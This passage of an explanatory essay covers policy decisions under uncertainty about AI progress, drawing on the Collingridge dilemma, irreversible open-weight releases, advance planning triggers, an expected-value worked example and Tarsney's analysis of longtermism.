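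Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody takes precautions, and people respond to a published forecast with precautions that lower the risk by half the published figure. A forecast of 40% would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, to 20%, and a forecast of 20% would lower it to 30%, so the first would be too high and the second too low. A forecast of about 27% would still be right after publication, because 40 − 27/2 is about 27. To find that figure, the forecaster has to know how people will respond. It is easier to publish two forecasts, one for what happens if nobody acts and another for what happens if people take specified precautions.

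### The Collingridge dilemma

Even people who agree that they should steer a technology may not know when. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

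Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could correct later, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He favoured keeping several technologies in use and avoiding projects with long construction times, very large units and high fixed costs. His case studies included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

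This flexibility usually costs extra. Suppose an electricity company can meet expected demand with one large power station costing 10 or with ten small ones costing 1.2 each. All ten small ones cost 12, but if demand turns out to be half what the company expected, it can stop after five and spend only 6. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is more than one in three.

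Collingridge also saw how a forecast can hide a mistake of this kind. Energy planners who fear shortages forecast high demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Customers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the forecasts appear correct. He called this the "hedging circle".

Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training, is one of the hardest decisions to reverse, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot get them back. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still withdraw it or add safeguards. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, conclude that society cannot rely on prevention alone once weights are public. They therefore recommend more research on how to withstand and recover from misuse, which is useful no matter when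 the most dangerous systems arrive.

Some people in the AI industry want to apply similar reasoning to the speed of progress. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed a letter saying the world may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments have to prepare this option before they know whether they will need it, because they could not arrange it quickly in an emergency.

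Collingridge's advice is harder to follow when a problem is urgent. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that climate change seems to require large changes soon, and that small, careful steps may be too slow. They also criticise him for not explaining how to decide who is affected by a technology or how to give those people real influence. Collingridge recognised that competition between companies or countries can narrow the choices available.

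Small steps also work only if people can see their mistakes in time to correct them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people might not get a chance to correct the first serious mistake with a superhuman AI, so the only reversible choice would be not to build it. But delay can do permanent harm too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Planning without a date

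Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for AI much as they prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. Defence planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans, and work out how they would respond, even when experts disagree about how likely the war is.

Different policies should depend on different evidence. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it, so security rules should respond to what AI can do in tests. Help for displaced workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages, but governments have to set up the means of delivering it years in advance. Support for research should continue no matter when people expect AI's effects to arrive.

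Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would lead planners to change their assumptions. For example, people who assume that very powerful AI is decades away should reconsider if AI can by itself complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. AI had not clearly met either condition by late 2026, but it seemed close to both, since agents were completing some week-long tasks and Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research.

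These triggers would prompt a review, not an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many other thresholds without dramatically changing policy, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. An automatic rule could therefore respond to the wrong thing, but a government that promises only a review can keep postponing action. Anthropic's delay leaves similar room for judgement. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend it if the company, which will judge its own progress, is "not satisfied" by January.

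To make forecasts more useful, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how the outcome would change under different policies. A minister who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell what to do about it. It would help more to know that a particular policy would reduce the chance to 12%. Such estimates are hard to check, though, because nobody sees what would have happened if the country had made the other choice.

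Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting organisations to be independent of AI companies. Their own report is an awkward example, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, although people directed and checked the work.

Preparing too early can also do harm. Expensive rules may favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the possibility of a catastrophe to justify almost any precaution. A government therefore has to compare the harm a particular measure would do with the harm it would prevent.

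### A decision that does not need an agreed probability

Suppose that a government can prepare for a sudden change caused by AI at a cost of 1, perhaps a billion dollars, and that this would prevent all the harm. If it waits and the change comes, the harm costs 3 if there is enough warning to react and 30 if there is not. The chance of a warning is 60%. These figures are invented, but they show how such a decision works. If the change comes, waiting costs on average

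0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.8

If the change never comes, waiting costs nothing. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of the change is more than 1/13.8, or about 7%. An official who puts the chance at 10% expects waiting to cost 1.38, and a colleague who puts it at 60% expects 8.28. Both expect waiting to cost more than preparing, so both should prepare, and they do not have to settle their disagreement first.

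They would still disagree about a more ambitious programme. Only the second official would support one that cost 5. The table shows how other changes to the example affect the result.

| Change to the example | Preparing is better if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 7% |
| Preparing costs 2 | 14% |
| Preparing prevents only half the harm | 14% |
| The chance of a warning is 95% | 23% |
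| Preparing has a 5% chance of causing a harm of 30 itself | 18% |
| Preparing helps only if there is a warning | 56% |
| The harm without a warning is 3,000 | 0.08% |

In the five rows where the threshold rises, the official who says 10% should wait and the one who says 60% should still prepare, so it matters again which of them is right. The threshold rises most if preparation is assumed not to help against a change without warning, because such a change accounts for 12 of the 13.8 that waiting is expected to cost. Before spending the money, the government would therefore learn more by testing whether its plans work in a surprise than by asking for a better estimate of the date.

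The last row shows the problem Sarma and colleagues warn about. If the possible harm is large enough, preparing looks worthwhile even when the change is extremely unlikely.

### Can anyone act for the far future?

Longtermists argue that the effects of our actions on the far future should largely decide what we do now, because so many people could live then. One objection is that nobody can predict those effects. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) tests this objection by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The money could instead help prevent human extinction, for example by funding pandemic research.

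Tarsney deliberately makes the second option look weak. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million of this work raises the chance by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in 100 trillion.

The benefit may not last either. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money had helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place anyway. After such an event, it no longer matters whether the money prevented extinction. If these events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is

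e^(−*rt*)

This reduces the value of distant benefits in the same way as a discount rate. If one such event happens every 10,000 years on average, the benefit expected in a given year falls to 37% of its initial value after 10,000 years, and to about 0.005% after 100,000.

If people never settle other star systems and their civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the $1 million adds, on average, 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year that its effect lasts. To match the 10,000 years from vitamin A, the effect must last about 83 million years on average. The rate of nullifying events must therefore be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, a requirement Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

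If people settle other stars, the number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Preventing extinction is then the better choice if events that would cancel its effect happen at a rate below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year, or one every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds a rate that low plausible but not obvious.

Allowing for uncertainty makes the longtermist case stronger. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle other stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events will happen no more than once in a million years. The chance of both is only one in a million, but the possible benefit is so large that preventing extinction now has an expected value about 47 times that of the vitamins.

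Tarsney is uneasy about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which philosophers call fanaticism. These probabilities are also hard to estimate. A reviewer of the 2023 version suggested a figure as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for one of Tarsney's more extravagant scenarios, in which people use the energy of whole stars to run simulated minds. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted he could not prove it. He concludes that unpredictability is a serious problem for longtermism but does not defeat it, and that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

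Other philosophers are more sceptical. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) suggests that longtermism may apply to fewer decisions than its supporters think. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that every action has so many possible consequences that nobody can justifiably expect it to improve the world a billion years from now. Tarsney could reply that extinction is unusually permanent, but that would not show that the lasting effects of preventing it are good.

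People who agree with Schwitzgebel can still have good reason to prepare for AI. Tarsney's far future begins a thousand years from now, but the government in the earlier example was trying to prevent harm within a few decades, much of it to people already alive.
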